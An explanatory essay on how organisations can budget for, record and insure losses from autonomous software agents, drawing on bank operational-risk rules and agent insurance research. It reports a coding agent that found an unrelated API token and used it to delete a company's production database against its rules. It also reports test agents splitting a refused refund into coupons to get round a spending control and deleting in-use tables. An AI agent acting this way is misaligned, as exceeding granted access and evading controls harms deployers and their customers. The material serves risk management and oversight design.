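# Budgeting for the Errors That Oversight Cannot Remove from Autonomous Software Agents

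## What remains after oversight, and how it is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in software, such as running commands or sending payments, with little step-by-step direction. Organisations use agents to change code, move money and answer customers, and some harmful errors get past the safeguards they put in place. An organisation that keeps its agents running has in effect accepted the cost of those errors, even if nobody has calculated it. Budgeting for agent errors means estimating that cost and finding the money for it, and in some cases deciding that no sum would make the risk acceptable.

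One case from April 2026 shows most of the difficulties. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where developers can try changes before customers see them (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, reports that the agent then searched for an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database,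 the live one that customers depended on. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

Several safeguards might have prevented this. The agent had written rules against running destructive commands unless a user asked for them, but such rules are only text that the model reads and cannot block a command. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it carried authority over the whole account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that narrower tokens did exist, but that the steps for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Users could undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard for 48 hours, whereas its API deleted immediately and without confirmation. Railway's staff apparently knew about this difference.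 Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and an employee replied in the support thread, Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

Crane published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when he still did not know whether Railway could recover anything. PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup. He had spent Saturday helping rental businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers stood at the counter, and he expected weeks of billing reconciliation. On Sunday, Railway restored the data from off-site disaster backups. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that this happened within 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive and Crane were in contact. Because the repair was short, most of the harm built up while PocketOS waited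 for it.

Neither Crane nor Railway gave a dollar figure for the loss. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) lists PocketOS, its customers and car rental businesses as the harmed parties but gives no amount. The known components are a weekend of disruption, a good deal of manual labour, some legal advice and whatever business the rental companies lost. Four months later, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) retold the incident without mentioning the recovery, so a reader who took a loss record from that version would enter three months of data as permanently lost. Its main point concerns who pays, because cyber insurance policies tend to be written for intrusions, and here the company's own agent used a valid key.

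### From misbehaviour to money

PocketOS was the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work, rather than the developer of the underlying model. Misbehaviour is any action by an agent that its deployer did not authorise or would not have approved, whether the agent made a mistake or pursued the task by forbidden means. Oversight is everything a deployer uses to prevent, catch or undo misbehaviour: permissions, automated monitors, human review and backups. Railway's off-site copies count as oversight, and the same nine-second incident could have done far more damage at a host without them.

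Residual risk is the risk that remains after oversight. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US standards agency NIST, uses an international standard's definition, the risk "remaining after risk treatment". NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and a budget needs the two parts separately. Frequency is how often loss events occur, where a loss event is an instance of misbehaviour that causes somebody a measurable loss. Severity is the size of each loss.

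A hypothetical deployer's agents carry out 240,000 tasks a year and misbehave in one task per thousand. Oversight stops or undoes nine in ten of those cases, leaving 24 that each cost money. The coming year has 100 equally likely outcomes. In 95 of them, the average loss is $2,500 per case, for a total of $60,000. In the other five, something goes badly wrong, and the year's losses are $0.4 million, $0.6 million, $0.9 million, $1.4 million and $3 million.

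| Quantity | Meaning | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | Cases before oversight acts | 240,000 × 1/1,000 = 240 a year |
| Frequency | Loss events that get past oversight | 240 − 216 = 24 a year |
| Mean severity | Average cost of a loss event over all 100 years | $12 million ÷ 2,400 events = $5,000 |
| Expected loss | Frequency × mean severity | 24 × $5,000 = $120,000 a year |
| Tail loss as value at risk (95%) | The level that losses stay at or below in 95 years of 100 | $60,000 |
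| Tail loss as conditional value at risk, CVaR (95%) | Average loss in the worst five years of 100 | $6.3 million ÷ 5 = $1.26 million |

The value at risk here is correct even though it is only half the expected loss, because it marks where the bad years begin and does not measure how bad they get. CVaR averages over the bad years, and in this example it is more than ten times the expected loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes insurance for agents, with a premium built from the expected loss and a weighted share of CVaR for each task.

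The example also shows how a deployer can underestimate its losses in good faith. In 95 years of 100 the deployer will record losses of $60,000, and an accountant who projects that figure forward will set aside only half the average annual loss. Ten years of records may not correct the error, since the chance that they contain no bad year is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. PocketOS is in a worse position. It has one loss event of unknown severity and no published count of the tasks its agent had completed without trouble, so outsiders cannot work out even a frequency.

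### Three meanings of "irreducible"

People sometimes call the errors that remain after oversight "irreducible". The word can mean that nothing could remove them even in principle, that removing them would cost more than the harm they cause, or that nobody has removed them yet. Each meaning leads to a quite different budget.

The claim that some errors are impossible to remove is the hardest to support. NIST comes close when it writes that "not all incidents and failures can be eliminated", but that is a remark about practice, in a passage on where to spend effort. A better argument starts with Xu and colleagues' observation that the same agent action can be harmless for one customer and catastrophic for another. A monitor that sees the action without all the surrounding facts will therefore sometimes misjudge it. This seems right, but only for a fixed set of permissions. An agent that cannot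 reach any key to the production database cannot delete that database, whatever mistakes it makes. The deployer can usually bring a particular error close to zero by removing the permission, but it then gives up the work that the permission allowed. Most claims of impossibility are really claims about how much the deployer would have to give up to remove the error.

Xu and colleagues state the price test exactly. Stepping in, for instance by sending an action to a human reviewer, is worthwhile when

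E[loss if allowed − loss if reviewed] ≥ cost of reviewing − cost of allowing,

where E stands for the expected value given what the deployer knows at that moment. Suppose that review costs the invented deployer $4 a task and catches everything. Reviewing all 240,000 tasks would cost $960,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $120,000, so the errors are irreducible in the economic sense. But suppose that 2 per cent of tasks touch production data and that these account for half the expected loss. Reviewing only those 4,800 tasks costs $19,200 and avoids $60,000. The same residual risk was partly reducible all along, for a deployer that knew where to look.

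Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how much the deployer fears a bad year. Xu and colleagues' fuller test adds λ × CVaR to the expected loss, where λ is a weight that expresses the cost of bearing tail risk. In the example, blanket review pays for itself once λ reaches two-thirds, where $120,000 + λ × $1.26 million equals $960,000. Two deployers with identical agents and losses could therefore disagree about whether the errors are worth removing without either being wrong.

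The PocketOS loss belongs with the errors that nobody has removed yet. Within days of the loss, Railway had given its API the same 48-hour delay that its dashboard already had. The change required no new research, and Railway could have made it after the April 13 deletion or before it. Deployers still have to pay for such losses until the gap is closed, so the budget should include them. But the entry should have an end date and name whoever is responsible for closing the gap. Otherwise, the deployer will keep budgeting for the fault after it is repaired or, more likely, the budget will become a reason to delay the repair.

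Most budgets for agent errors cover errors that would cost more to remove than to tolerate and errors that have not yet been removed. Cheaper review reduces the first group and repairs reduce the second, while a deployer that gives its agents new permissions may increase both.

### Setting a tolerance and showing that it is met

A risk tolerance is the amount of residual risk that an organisation has decided to accept, stated as a limit that it could exceed, such as "no more than $200,000 of agent losses in a year". A board could adopt this limit without any data, because it expresses what the organisation is willing and able to bear. NIST likewise describes tolerance as readiness to bear risk in pursuit of objectives. It prescribes no level and expects organisations to define a reasonable one where no guideline exists.

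An estimate measures what the agents will actually do, and it may not be ready in time. NIST warns that risks measured in laboratories or other controlled environments may differ from those that emerge in real use. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that insurers have no claim histories for AI agents yet, and tested their pricing method on a simulated portfolio, records of coding agents at work and a catalogue of past security incidents.

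A deployer that tolerates one loss event per 10,000 tasks needs about 30,000 tasks in a row without a loss event to show with 95 per cent confidence that its agents do better than this. An agent exactly at the limit would complete that many without a loss event only one time in twenty. At 20,000 tasks a month, the test takes six weeks. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the agent stays the same throughout, so a model update in week four would invalidate it. Showing that very expensive years are as rare as the deployer requires would take decades.

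British financial regulation offers a precedent for separating the two steps. Under rules that took effect on 31 March 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to set an impact tolerance for each important business service, meaning the maximum disruption the firm could tolerate without harm to consumers, firms or markets. Firms had to set their tolerances at the start, but the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) confirms that they had until 31 March 2025 to complete the mapping and testing that would let them stay within those limits. Established firms with years of outage records thus had three years between setting their limits and showing they could stay within them. Deployers of agents have shorter records, and what they are measuring changes faster.

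So a deployer can set a tolerance before deployment. Whether it can also show in advance that its agents will stay within that tolerance is a separate question, and much of the disagreement about budgeting comes from confusing the two. PocketOS had something like a tolerance of zero for deletions that nobody had requested, since its rules forbade them, but it lacked evidence that its set-up would keep to that limit. "I thought we were protected," Crane told ABC News afterwards, in the interview that Leib reported.

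A tolerance is useful even without an estimate, because it sets the point at which the deployer should stop. NIST says that where a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment should cease until people can manage that risk sufficiently. This works tolerably well for small, frequent losses, because the deployer can halt the agents once the total passes the limit. It works poorly where a single event could exceed the limit, because the deployer would stop only after the harm that the limit was meant to prevent.

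### Four views and the facts that divide them

There are four main views on what a deployer should do about the errors that remain after oversight. In the first, the deployer treats agent errors as banks treat fraud and system failures, recording losses and setting aside money for both expected losses and rare, large ones. In the second, represented by Xu and colleagues, each task is priced and the risk is passed to an insurer. In the third, the deployer sets an error budget, which is the number of failures allowed in a period, stops making changes once the agents have used it up, and revises the number with experience. The fourth is that some harms should have no budget, and an agent that could cause them should not run.

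These views differ partly in values, but five questions of fact do much of the work:

1. How often do deployed agents misbehave? An error budget needs failures that are frequent enough to count.
2. What do loss events cost, and do the existing records show it? Funding on the banking model depends on a loss history, and the PocketOS entry has a blank where the amount should be.
3. How much of the remaining misbehaviour could more oversight remove, and at what price? If the answer is "most of it, cheaply", money held against losses would do more good as prevention.
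4. Can anyone predict an agent's failure rate before deployment? An insurer has to quote its premium in advance, whereas a deployer can correct a failure allowance as it goes.
5. Do large losses arrive together? A common cause, meaning a single fault such as a bad model update that makes many agents fail at once, could exhaust a reserve or an insurance pool whose owner had assumed that losses come one at a time.

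## The view that agent errors should be funded like a bank's operational losses

Supporters of the banking view think that deployers should fund their agents' errors the way banks fund operational losses. Banks have dealt for decades with mistyped payments, system outages, and procedures that miss unforeseen cases. They pay for ordinary failures out of income and hold capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, against rare large ones.

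*Operational risk*, a topic guide from the trade publication Risk.net, dates the industry's attention to these failures to the collapse of Barings Bank in 1995. A Barings trader in Singapore also controlled the office that settled his trades, which let him hide losses until they ruined the bank. International capital rules have covered such failures since 2004. The Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes those rules, currently defines operational risk in *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition includes fines and legal settlements but excludes damage to reputation and the results of bad strategy.

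An agent shares features with all three internal sources of loss. It makes choices with delegated authority, as an employee does, but it is also software and works within a process of permissions and approvals. The PocketOS loss involved all three. The agent used a key it had found, Railway's API deleted the data without requiring confirmation, and the company did not know how much authority the key gave. A bank could record and pay for such a loss without first deciding which of these was the real cause.

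Recording agents' errors alongside everyone else's also lets a deployer see whether its total losses have risen or fallen. When an agent replaces a team of clerks, its mistakes replace theirs, and a deployer that counts only the agent's errors cannot compare the two.

The Basel Committee sorts operational losses into seven event types. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Basel event type | What it covers | How an agent might cause it |
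|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Deliberate fraud or evasion of law or company policy involving an insider | No clear equivalent, since an agent is not a party and its intent is disputed |
| External fraud | Fraud by an outsider | A customer tricks a refund agent into paying |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment or safety law | A scheduling agent breaks rules on working hours |
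| Clients, products and business practices | Failures of duty to clients, and flawed products | An agent shows one client another's records |
| Damage to physical assets | Disasters, vandalism and similar events | Rare for agents that act only in software |
| Business disruption and system failures | Outages | An agent takes a service offline |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed transactions and clerical errors | An agent pays an invoice twice |

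Most agent errors fit one of the categories banks use for operational losses. An agent that pursues its task by forbidden means is harder to classify. In an employee, the same conduct would look like unauthorised activity and so fall under internal fraud.

### From loss records to a bad year

Once a bank has a record of its losses, it can try to estimate how bad a year might get. The standard method is the loss distribution approach, which treats the year's total as the sum of a random number of random losses:

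S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

S is the total loss for the year and N is the number of loss events. N follows a frequency distribution, commonly the Poisson, which describes independent events that arrive at a steady average rate. Each X is the size of one loss and follows a severity distribution that the bank fits to its records. A computer draws a value for N, draws that many losses, adds them up, and repeats this perhaps a million times. From the simulated totals, the bank estimates the expected loss and the value at risk, usually at the 99.9 per cent level.

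There is a shortcut when severities have heavy tails, meaning that a few losses dwarf all the others. Klaus Böcker and Claudia Klüppelberg published it in 2005, and it goes by the name of the single-loss approximation:

VaR(α) ≈ F⁻¹(1 − (1 − α)/λ)

Here α is the confidence level, such as 0.999, and λ is the average number of loss events a year. (Xu and colleagues use the same letter for the weight on tail risk.) F is the severity distribution, so F(x) is the probability that a single loss is no larger than x. Its inverse, F⁻¹, converts a probability into the size of a loss.

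When losses are heavy-tailed, a very large annual total nearly always comes mostly from one very large loss. The chance that the year's total exceeds some very large sum x is therefore close to the chance that a single loss exceeds x, which is about λ × (1 − F(x)). Setting this equal to 1 − α and solving for x gives the approximation.

It also shows how much the bank has to guess. The hypothetical deployer of the previous section has 24 loss events a year, so its 99.9 per cent figure depends on the size of loss that only one event in 24,000 exceeds. Ten years of records would contain only 240 events, and to estimate larger losses the deployer has to assume a shape for the tail. The one-in-24,000 loss is ten times the one-in-240 loss if the chance of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x², but about forty times if the chance falls in proportion to 1/x^1.25. Only the largest few dozen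 losses help to distinguish these shapes, and they are too few to show which is right.

A deployer can narrow the range by capping each loss, for example with a payment limit that the agent cannot change. The shortcut then stops working, because its answer can never exceed the cap, even though several losses in one year can add up to more than the cap.

### Why regulators gave up on the models

The Basel rules of 2004 let banks set their own operational risk capital with models of this kind if the result met a standard comparable to the 99.9 per cent level over one year. Losses should then exceed the capital in only one year in a thousand. Banks needed five years of their own loss data, or three when they first adopted such models. They supplemented this data with other banks' losses, scenarios their staff wrote, and judgements about their own controls, so two similar banks could arrive at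 very different figures.

According to *Operational risk*, huge and unforeseen losses after the 2008 financial crisis severely set back the attempt to model operational risk. Many of the largest were legal losses. In August 2014, for example, Bank of America agreed to pay $16.65 billion to settle American claims over mortgage securities. Such settlements were a problem for the models' assumptions as well as their estimates. They came years after the conduct that led to them, and the losses were far from independent because many banks had sold the same kinds of product.

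In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed a single standardised formula to replace both the banks' models and the simpler methods used alongside them. The Committee settled the details in December 2017, and the text took effect on 1 January 2023.

The formula starts from the size of the bank. A measure called the Business Indicator adds up interest, fee and trading items from the bank's accounts, averaged over three years. The bank takes 12 per cent of the first €1 billion, 15 per cent of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18 per cent of anything above that. The result is the Business Indicator Component, or BIC. The Internal Loss Multiplier, or ILM, then adjusts it for the bank's loss history:

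Capital = BIC × ILM

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

LC, the Loss Component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over the previous ten years, ln is the natural logarithm, and e is about 2.718. In the Basel Committee's example, a Business Indicator of €35 billion gives a BIC of €5.37 billion. If that bank's losses average €358 million a year, the multiplier is 1. Doubling those losses would raise its capital by 24 per cent, and multiplying them by ten would roughly double it. A bank with no recorded losses would still hold 54 per cent of its BIC.

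Banks with a Business Indicator of €1 billion or less normally use a multiplier of 1, as do banks without five years of good loss data. National supervisors may also fix the multiplier at 1 for all banks, which removes loss history from the calculation. The *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association through which financial firms pool their loss records, shows how far countries have diverged.

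| Jurisdiction | Start date | Does loss history affect capital? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 January 2023 | No |
| Canada | February 2023 | Yes, except under a simplified approach for smaller banks |
| Singapore | 1 July 2024 | Yes, optional for smaller banks |
| European Union | 1 January 2025 | No |
| Switzerland | 1 January 2025 | Yes |
| South Africa | 1 July 2025 | Yes for larger banks, as proposed |
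| United Kingdom | 1 January 2027 | No |
| India | Not set | Yes, except for smaller banks |
| United States | Unconfirmed at the September 2024 re-proposal | No, as re-proposed |

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority left loss history out for reasons that bear directly on agents. It objected that capital under the formula rises more slowly than losses do. It also argued that rare, large losses differ too much from one another to predict the next one well, and that old losses become less informative as a bank's business changes. An agent's loss history may become outdated sooner than a bank's, because a bank's business may change substantially over ten years, while a deployer may replace the model behind its agents several times in a single year.

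The size measure, the Business Indicator, also fails to reflect the use of agents. It excludes administrative expenses such as staff and IT costs, so a bank could hand its payment operations to agents without changing the measure. Where the multiplier is also fixed at 1, the bank's capital requirement would barely reflect the new risk, even after losses had begun.

### How agent errors enter the records

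The rules for recording losses are easier to apply to agents than the capital formula is. The Basel Committee requires larger banks to record every loss event of €20,000 or more, net of recoveries, although supervisors may raise the threshold to €100,000. For each event, the bank records when it happened, when the bank discovered it and when the bank entered the loss in its accounts. It also records the gross amount, any money recovered and a description of the causes. The loss includes legal fees and repairs, but not the cost of improvements made afterwards.

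A deployer would need a much lower threshold. The hypothetical deployer has 24 losses averaging $2,500 in an ordinary year, and a bank could leave out all of them. But the committee also tells banks to group losses with the same root cause into one event. If a single faulty model update had caused all 24, a bank would have to record them as one loss of $60,000. A deployer could group its losses this way only if it kept a record of their causes.

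Bank loss records also cover only the bank's own costs. The committee's list of what to include omits the firm's lost sales, and the records include harm to customers only when the bank pays for it. In the PocketOS case, the cost of the company's legal advice would count, but the car rental businesses' lost weekend would not unless PocketOS compensated them. A reserve sized from such records would cover the deployer's losses but leave out a good part of the harm.

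In the European Union, loss history has no effect on capital, but banks with a Business Indicator of €750 million or more must still keep ten years of loss data. To classify these losses, the European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Final Report on the mandates in the operational risk loss group* (2025) proposes dividing the seven event types into 26 categories and adding attributes, which are labels for themes that cut across the categories. There are attributes for cyber attacks, third parties and greenwashing, but none for AI. An error in an AI component of a model "could fall under the scope of model risk", according to the description of one category. The EBA left out a separate field for causes because it thought the categories and attributes would reveal them, which seems optimistic for agents. A bank could file a deleted database under system failure or data management, and a supervisor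 could not tell from either label that an agent had deleted it.

ORX's system handles this better. Its *Cause and Impact Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2020) separates an event from its causes and consequences. According to Deloitte's *CTRL + Operational Risk*, ORX has since added an "AI/ML" flag, which a bank can attach to an incident whatever its main category. The bank can then find its AI losses later without inventing a new type of risk. Deloitte calls the flag a useful workaround but notes that some AI problems, such as fabricated output and agents pursuing unintended goals, do not fit naturally into any of ORX's main categories.

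The flag is less certain to produce shared data on agents. When ORX announced that it would add risk flags to its pooled loss records, it gave climate, cyber, resilience and third-party risk as examples and did not mention AI. ORX's *The power of a common language*, an account of the first round of data under the new system, reports that many material risks became visible only when banks used the flags and finer categories. The same is likely true of risks from agents, so a bank that skips the flag will probably lose sight of them.

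Politano's *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (2026) applies the separation of causes, events and impacts to agents. An incident may have several causes and impacts, but the deployer must assign it one primary event to avoid counting the same loss twice. In one example, a customer exploits weak identity checks to get a large refund from an agent. The weak checks are the cause, external fraud is the event, and the money paid out is the impact. Many firms would enter such a case in their risk register under the technical weakness, which gives the board little idea of what the firm could lose.

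Politano's scheme can be hard to apply because it separates some errors by their cause. It distinguishes "unauthorized execution" from "autonomous policy violation" by whether an outsider manipulated the agent. The PocketOS deletion would be a policy violation, since nobody had tampered with the agent. If a malicious instruction hidden in a file had caused the same deletion, it would be unauthorized execution, even though the loss would be identical. A deployer that cannot reconstruct why its agent acted will sometimes have to guess the category.

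Banks disagree about how to classify AI risk. It entered Risk.net's annual poll in fifth place, as reported in *Top 10 op risks* (2026), and firms were split over whether it was a risk of its own or a driver of other risks. Deloitte's impression is that most banks are fitting it into their existing categories. Banks also disagree about who should manage it. Risk.net's *Banks split over AI risk management* describes one camp that leaves AI to the specialists who validate models and another that wants senior leadership to oversee it as a risk to the whole enterprise. Lloyds Banking Group takes the first approach and gives its model risk office ultimate responsibility for the roll-out of AI systems, according to Risk.net's *Lloyds draws a (second) line on AI risk*.

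Risk.net's benchmarking study of 61 banks, whose headline results appear in *Operational Risk*, found that accountability for AI risk was fragmented and that most banks lacked enough controls to contain it. Since banks have these problems despite their risk departments and decades of practice, a software company that adopts their approach should expect to spend longer deciding who owns the risk than calculating how much to set aside.

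### What is left without the models

Banks could not model their worst years, so a company with two dozen agent losses a year has little hope of modelling its own. This objection is correct about the capital models, and a deployer that quotes a 99.9 per cent loss figure for its agents is mostly reporting its own assumptions.

But regulators still required banks to record losses when they abandoned the models. Under the Basel text, banks with a Business Indicator above €1 billion must publish ten years of annual losses, even if those losses don't affect their capital requirements. The American re-proposal of September 2024 dropped loss history from the capital charge, but ORX notes that it explicitly required banks to collect descriptive information about losses above $20,000.

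Banks also share loss records through ORX. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 loss events with gross losses of €674 billion, or about €520,000 per event. Total losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years, but the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled. A bank that tracked only its annual total could have missed that increase, and a bank with few such failures might have attributed them to bad luck. Shared records can therefore reveal a change in risk without any model of the tail. They don't prove that keeping records reduces losses, and ORX has an interest in presenting its data as useful.

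For rare, very large losses, many banks now rely on scenarios, which are structured descriptions of a plausible disaster with an estimate of its cost. Risk.net's benchmarking found that regional banks prefer scenarios to modelling, while the largest international banks still model "for now". Half the banks in the study use scenarios to set the extra capital they hold against failures at suppliers.

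Scenario analysis suits agents because it needs no loss history. A deployer can list what its agent can reach, then estimate what the most damaging action would cost and how long the repair would take. PocketOS could have estimated the cost of losing its production database and backups together, but it did not know that its agent could reach a key that could delete both. The exercise therefore depends on an accurate inventory of permissions. That inventory may be more useful than the loss estimate, because the deployer can use it to remove permissions it did not mean to grant.

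Without the capital models, the banking approach consists of an operating budget for ordinary losses, a reserve based on scenarios, a record of losses and their causes, and a named person responsible for all of it. A large deployer could adopt this immediately. A small one can keep the records but may be unable to set aside enough for a loss that would close the business, and would then need an insurer to cover it. At a deployer of any size, the reserve gives nobody a reason to withhold a particular task from an agent, because it pays for losses across the whole organisation and the team that assigns the task does not pay for the risk it adds.

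## The view that each agent task should be priced and insured

Pricing agent errors task by task and passing the risk to an insurer is attractive because a team that paid for the risk of every task it gave to an agent would have a reason to reduce that risk. If letting an agent alter a live database carried a $12,000 premium, and letting it search some files cost almost nothing, the team would look for a safer way to alter the database.

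*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case for pricing and insuring each agent task. It argues that an insurance premium puts a figure on the cost of residual risk before anything goes wrong. It also argues that insurers have better incentives than the firms that audit and certify AI systems. An auditor is paid whether or not the client's safeguards work, but an insurer pays the claims, so it has a reason to inspect the safeguards and charge less where they are good.

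Trout and colleagues cite American anaesthesia as one precedent. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society pooled confidential claims files, studied what had gone wrong and used the lessons to write standards of practice. Doctors who adopted the standards got premium cuts of 15 to 25 per cent. By the 1990s the death rate among patients was one in 100,000, a tenth of what it had been two decades earlier, and Trout and colleagues credit the claims project with a large part of the fall. The lessons stayed useful to anaesthetists for years, but agents change much faster. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so insurers will learn little about new agents from old claims. They want insurers to rely on technical tests instead, and to track how much each client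 uses its agents.

Trout and three co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, and four other co-authors work for the insurer QBE. Both companies would gain from a larger market. Trout and the co-authors chose mostly successes as precedents, although they treat the long confusion over what cyber insurance covers as a warning.

### Pricing a single task

Xu and colleagues supply the formulas. They insure each episode, which combines a customer, a task and a trace (the log of what the agent did), and they reject charging by model alone. The customer matters because it determines what the agent can damage. They assume average exposed assets of $2,000 for a customer whose agents mostly read documents, $35,000 for a software company and $250,000 for a financial operations team.

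Fixed rules then convert the trace into a dollar amount. Xu and colleagues chose rules over an AI judge so that a customer or a claims adjuster could check the result. The rules sort each action into a class, such as read, write, delete or payment, and give it five scores. In their worked example, an agent repairs a date-reading program, then runs a migration (a bulk rewrite of records) on a live database. The migration scores as follows.

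| Score | What it measures | Migration | Weight in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | How hard the action is to undo | 0.90 | Multiplies the sum of the others |
| Blast radius | How many files, records or services it affects | 0.85, rescaled to 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty | How much the agent's choice varies between repeated samples | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Timing | When the action comes, and whether anyone could still catch an error | 0.80 | 0.15 |
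| Attribution | How clearly the evidence would show that the agent caused the loss | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The action's score is 0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90), or 0.621. Because irreversibility multiplies everything else, a read-only action scores zero however uncertain the agent is. Irreversibility is 1.00 for a permanent deletion and 0.70 for a recoverable one. On this scale, the 48-hour delay that Railway added after the PocketOS incident would have cut the deletion's score by 30 per cent.

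The run's overall score gives 60 per cent of the weight to the average action and 40 per cent to the worst ones, so that a single dangerous step cannot disappear among harmless ones. The example has ten actions, most of them reads, and the run scores 0.29. An S-shaped curve converts that into a 22.1 per cent chance of a loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium then follows from

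Premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × CVaR + administration

where θ is a margin on ordinary losses and λ is the weight on tail loss. With θ at 0.05, λ at 0.3, a CVaR of $18,327 and $50 for administration, the premium is $12,324. The CVaR looks too low. If the chance of losing $29,200 is 22.1 per cent, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes all include that loss, so their average should be at least $29,200 and the premium should exceed $15,000.

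The full method charges only for the part of a loss that the insurer would pay:

Expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

The chance of a loss is p and its size is S. D is the deductible, C is the policy limit and ρ is the share of the covered loss that the deployer bears. The factor v discounts losses that would be hard to attribute to the agent. Suppose a policy has a $5,000 deductible, a $20,000 limit and a 10 per cent deployer share. On a $30,000 loss, even with perfect evidence that the agent caused it, the insurer pays $18,000 and the deployer bears the other $12,000.

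A deployer therefore shouldn't treat its premium as an estimate of its residual risk. The attribution score illustrates the difference. Better logs can raise a premium because they make more of the same losses valid claims. The insurer pays nothing for harm that nobody can trace to the agent, even though people still suffer that harm.

### Transferring a loss and preventing it

Buying insurance doesn't make an agent less likely to delete a database. In Xu and colleagues' tests, more accurate pricing didn't change the tail loss, because a premium only changes who pays for it. The tail loss fell only when something stopped or checked the agent before it acted.

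Their rule, set out earlier, is to review an action when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. They compared this rule with other policies on 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents.

| Policy | Share of runs reviewed or stopped | Tail loss (95% CVaR) |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing only | None | About $11,000 |
| Step in whenever the agent uses a dangerous type of tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Follow the advice of a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
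| Step in when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The $11,000 figure follows from the 72 per cent reduction that Xu and colleagues report. The agents' actions in these runs are real, but Xu and colleagues used the same rules to calculate the dollar losses and to choose which runs to review, an advantage the AI panel did not have. The result shows how much review a deployer could save if the rules valued its losses correctly.

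The price can still lead to prevention. Xu and colleagues assume that a review costs a software company $80, so a team facing a $12,324 premium for one migration would have a colleague review it first. They also found that, when tail risk was expensive to bear, intervening raised the insurable share of their synthetic tasks from 51.5 to 67.5 per cent. On the recorded coding runs, the share rose only from 83.6 to 83.9 per cent.

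*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) combines the price and the control in one mechanism. The deployer sets a reserve, the amount of risk allowed for a piece of work. Before an agent changes anything, software outside the model makes a cautious estimate of how much more harm the action could do than a fixed safe alternative. If the reserve covers that estimate, the software deducts it and permits the action. Otherwise it permits only the safe alternative, such as a preview instead of an overwrite or a draft for human approval instead of a large refund. Reading, adding records and making small payments do not reduce the reserve, but reversible overwrites do. The software does not refund the deduction when no harm results, so an agent can exhaust its reserve without making a mistake.

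Chen replayed 360 recorded runs of database work under different reserves. With a reserve of 5,500 units or less, agents caused no loss because they lacked the authority to take any action that carried a charge. At 6,250 units the average loss was $227. At 6,500 units, enough to cover the charge of about 6,400 for deleting a table, 53 per cent of the runs included a destructive action and the average loss rose to $947. That was most of the average loss with no limits, which ranged from $988 to $1,226 across the three models.

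The same pattern appeared in a small live trial. Three models each attempted two tasks five times, and a reserve of 500 units prevented the loss in all 30 runs. With 6,500 units, the two OpenAI models deleted an in-use table in every run, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. The right reserve also depends heavily on the type of work. Releasing half of an agent's authority took 289 units for customer refunds and 6,457 for databases, a 22-fold difference.

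Chen proves that, with a chosen probability, total losses will stay within the total deducted if each estimate is cautious enough. That condition is demanding because 95 per cent confidence over 100 actions requires each estimate to cover its action's loss 99.95 per cent of the time. Meeting it means estimating rare losses, the same problem that the banks failed to solve.

Agents can also get around a badly designed reserve. In one of Chen's tests, a $500 refund needed 675 units and the software refused it, but ten $50 coupons needed none and went through. Chen fixed this by adding up payments to the same customer before approving any of them. The design does not protect against an agent that gets access by another route, and it explicitly excludes stolen or leaked credentials. PocketOS's agent found a working key in a file and called Railway directly, so a reserve on its approved tools would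 not have stopped it.

### Whether premiums would be accurate and sufficient

Xu and colleagues found that charging every customer of the same model the same price produced an average pricing error of $17,700 per episode. Pricing by customer, task and trace cut it to $569. Under the flat price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial customers got a subsidy of up to $55,000. This would lead to adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave, the average risk of those remaining rises, and the insurer has to raise the price.

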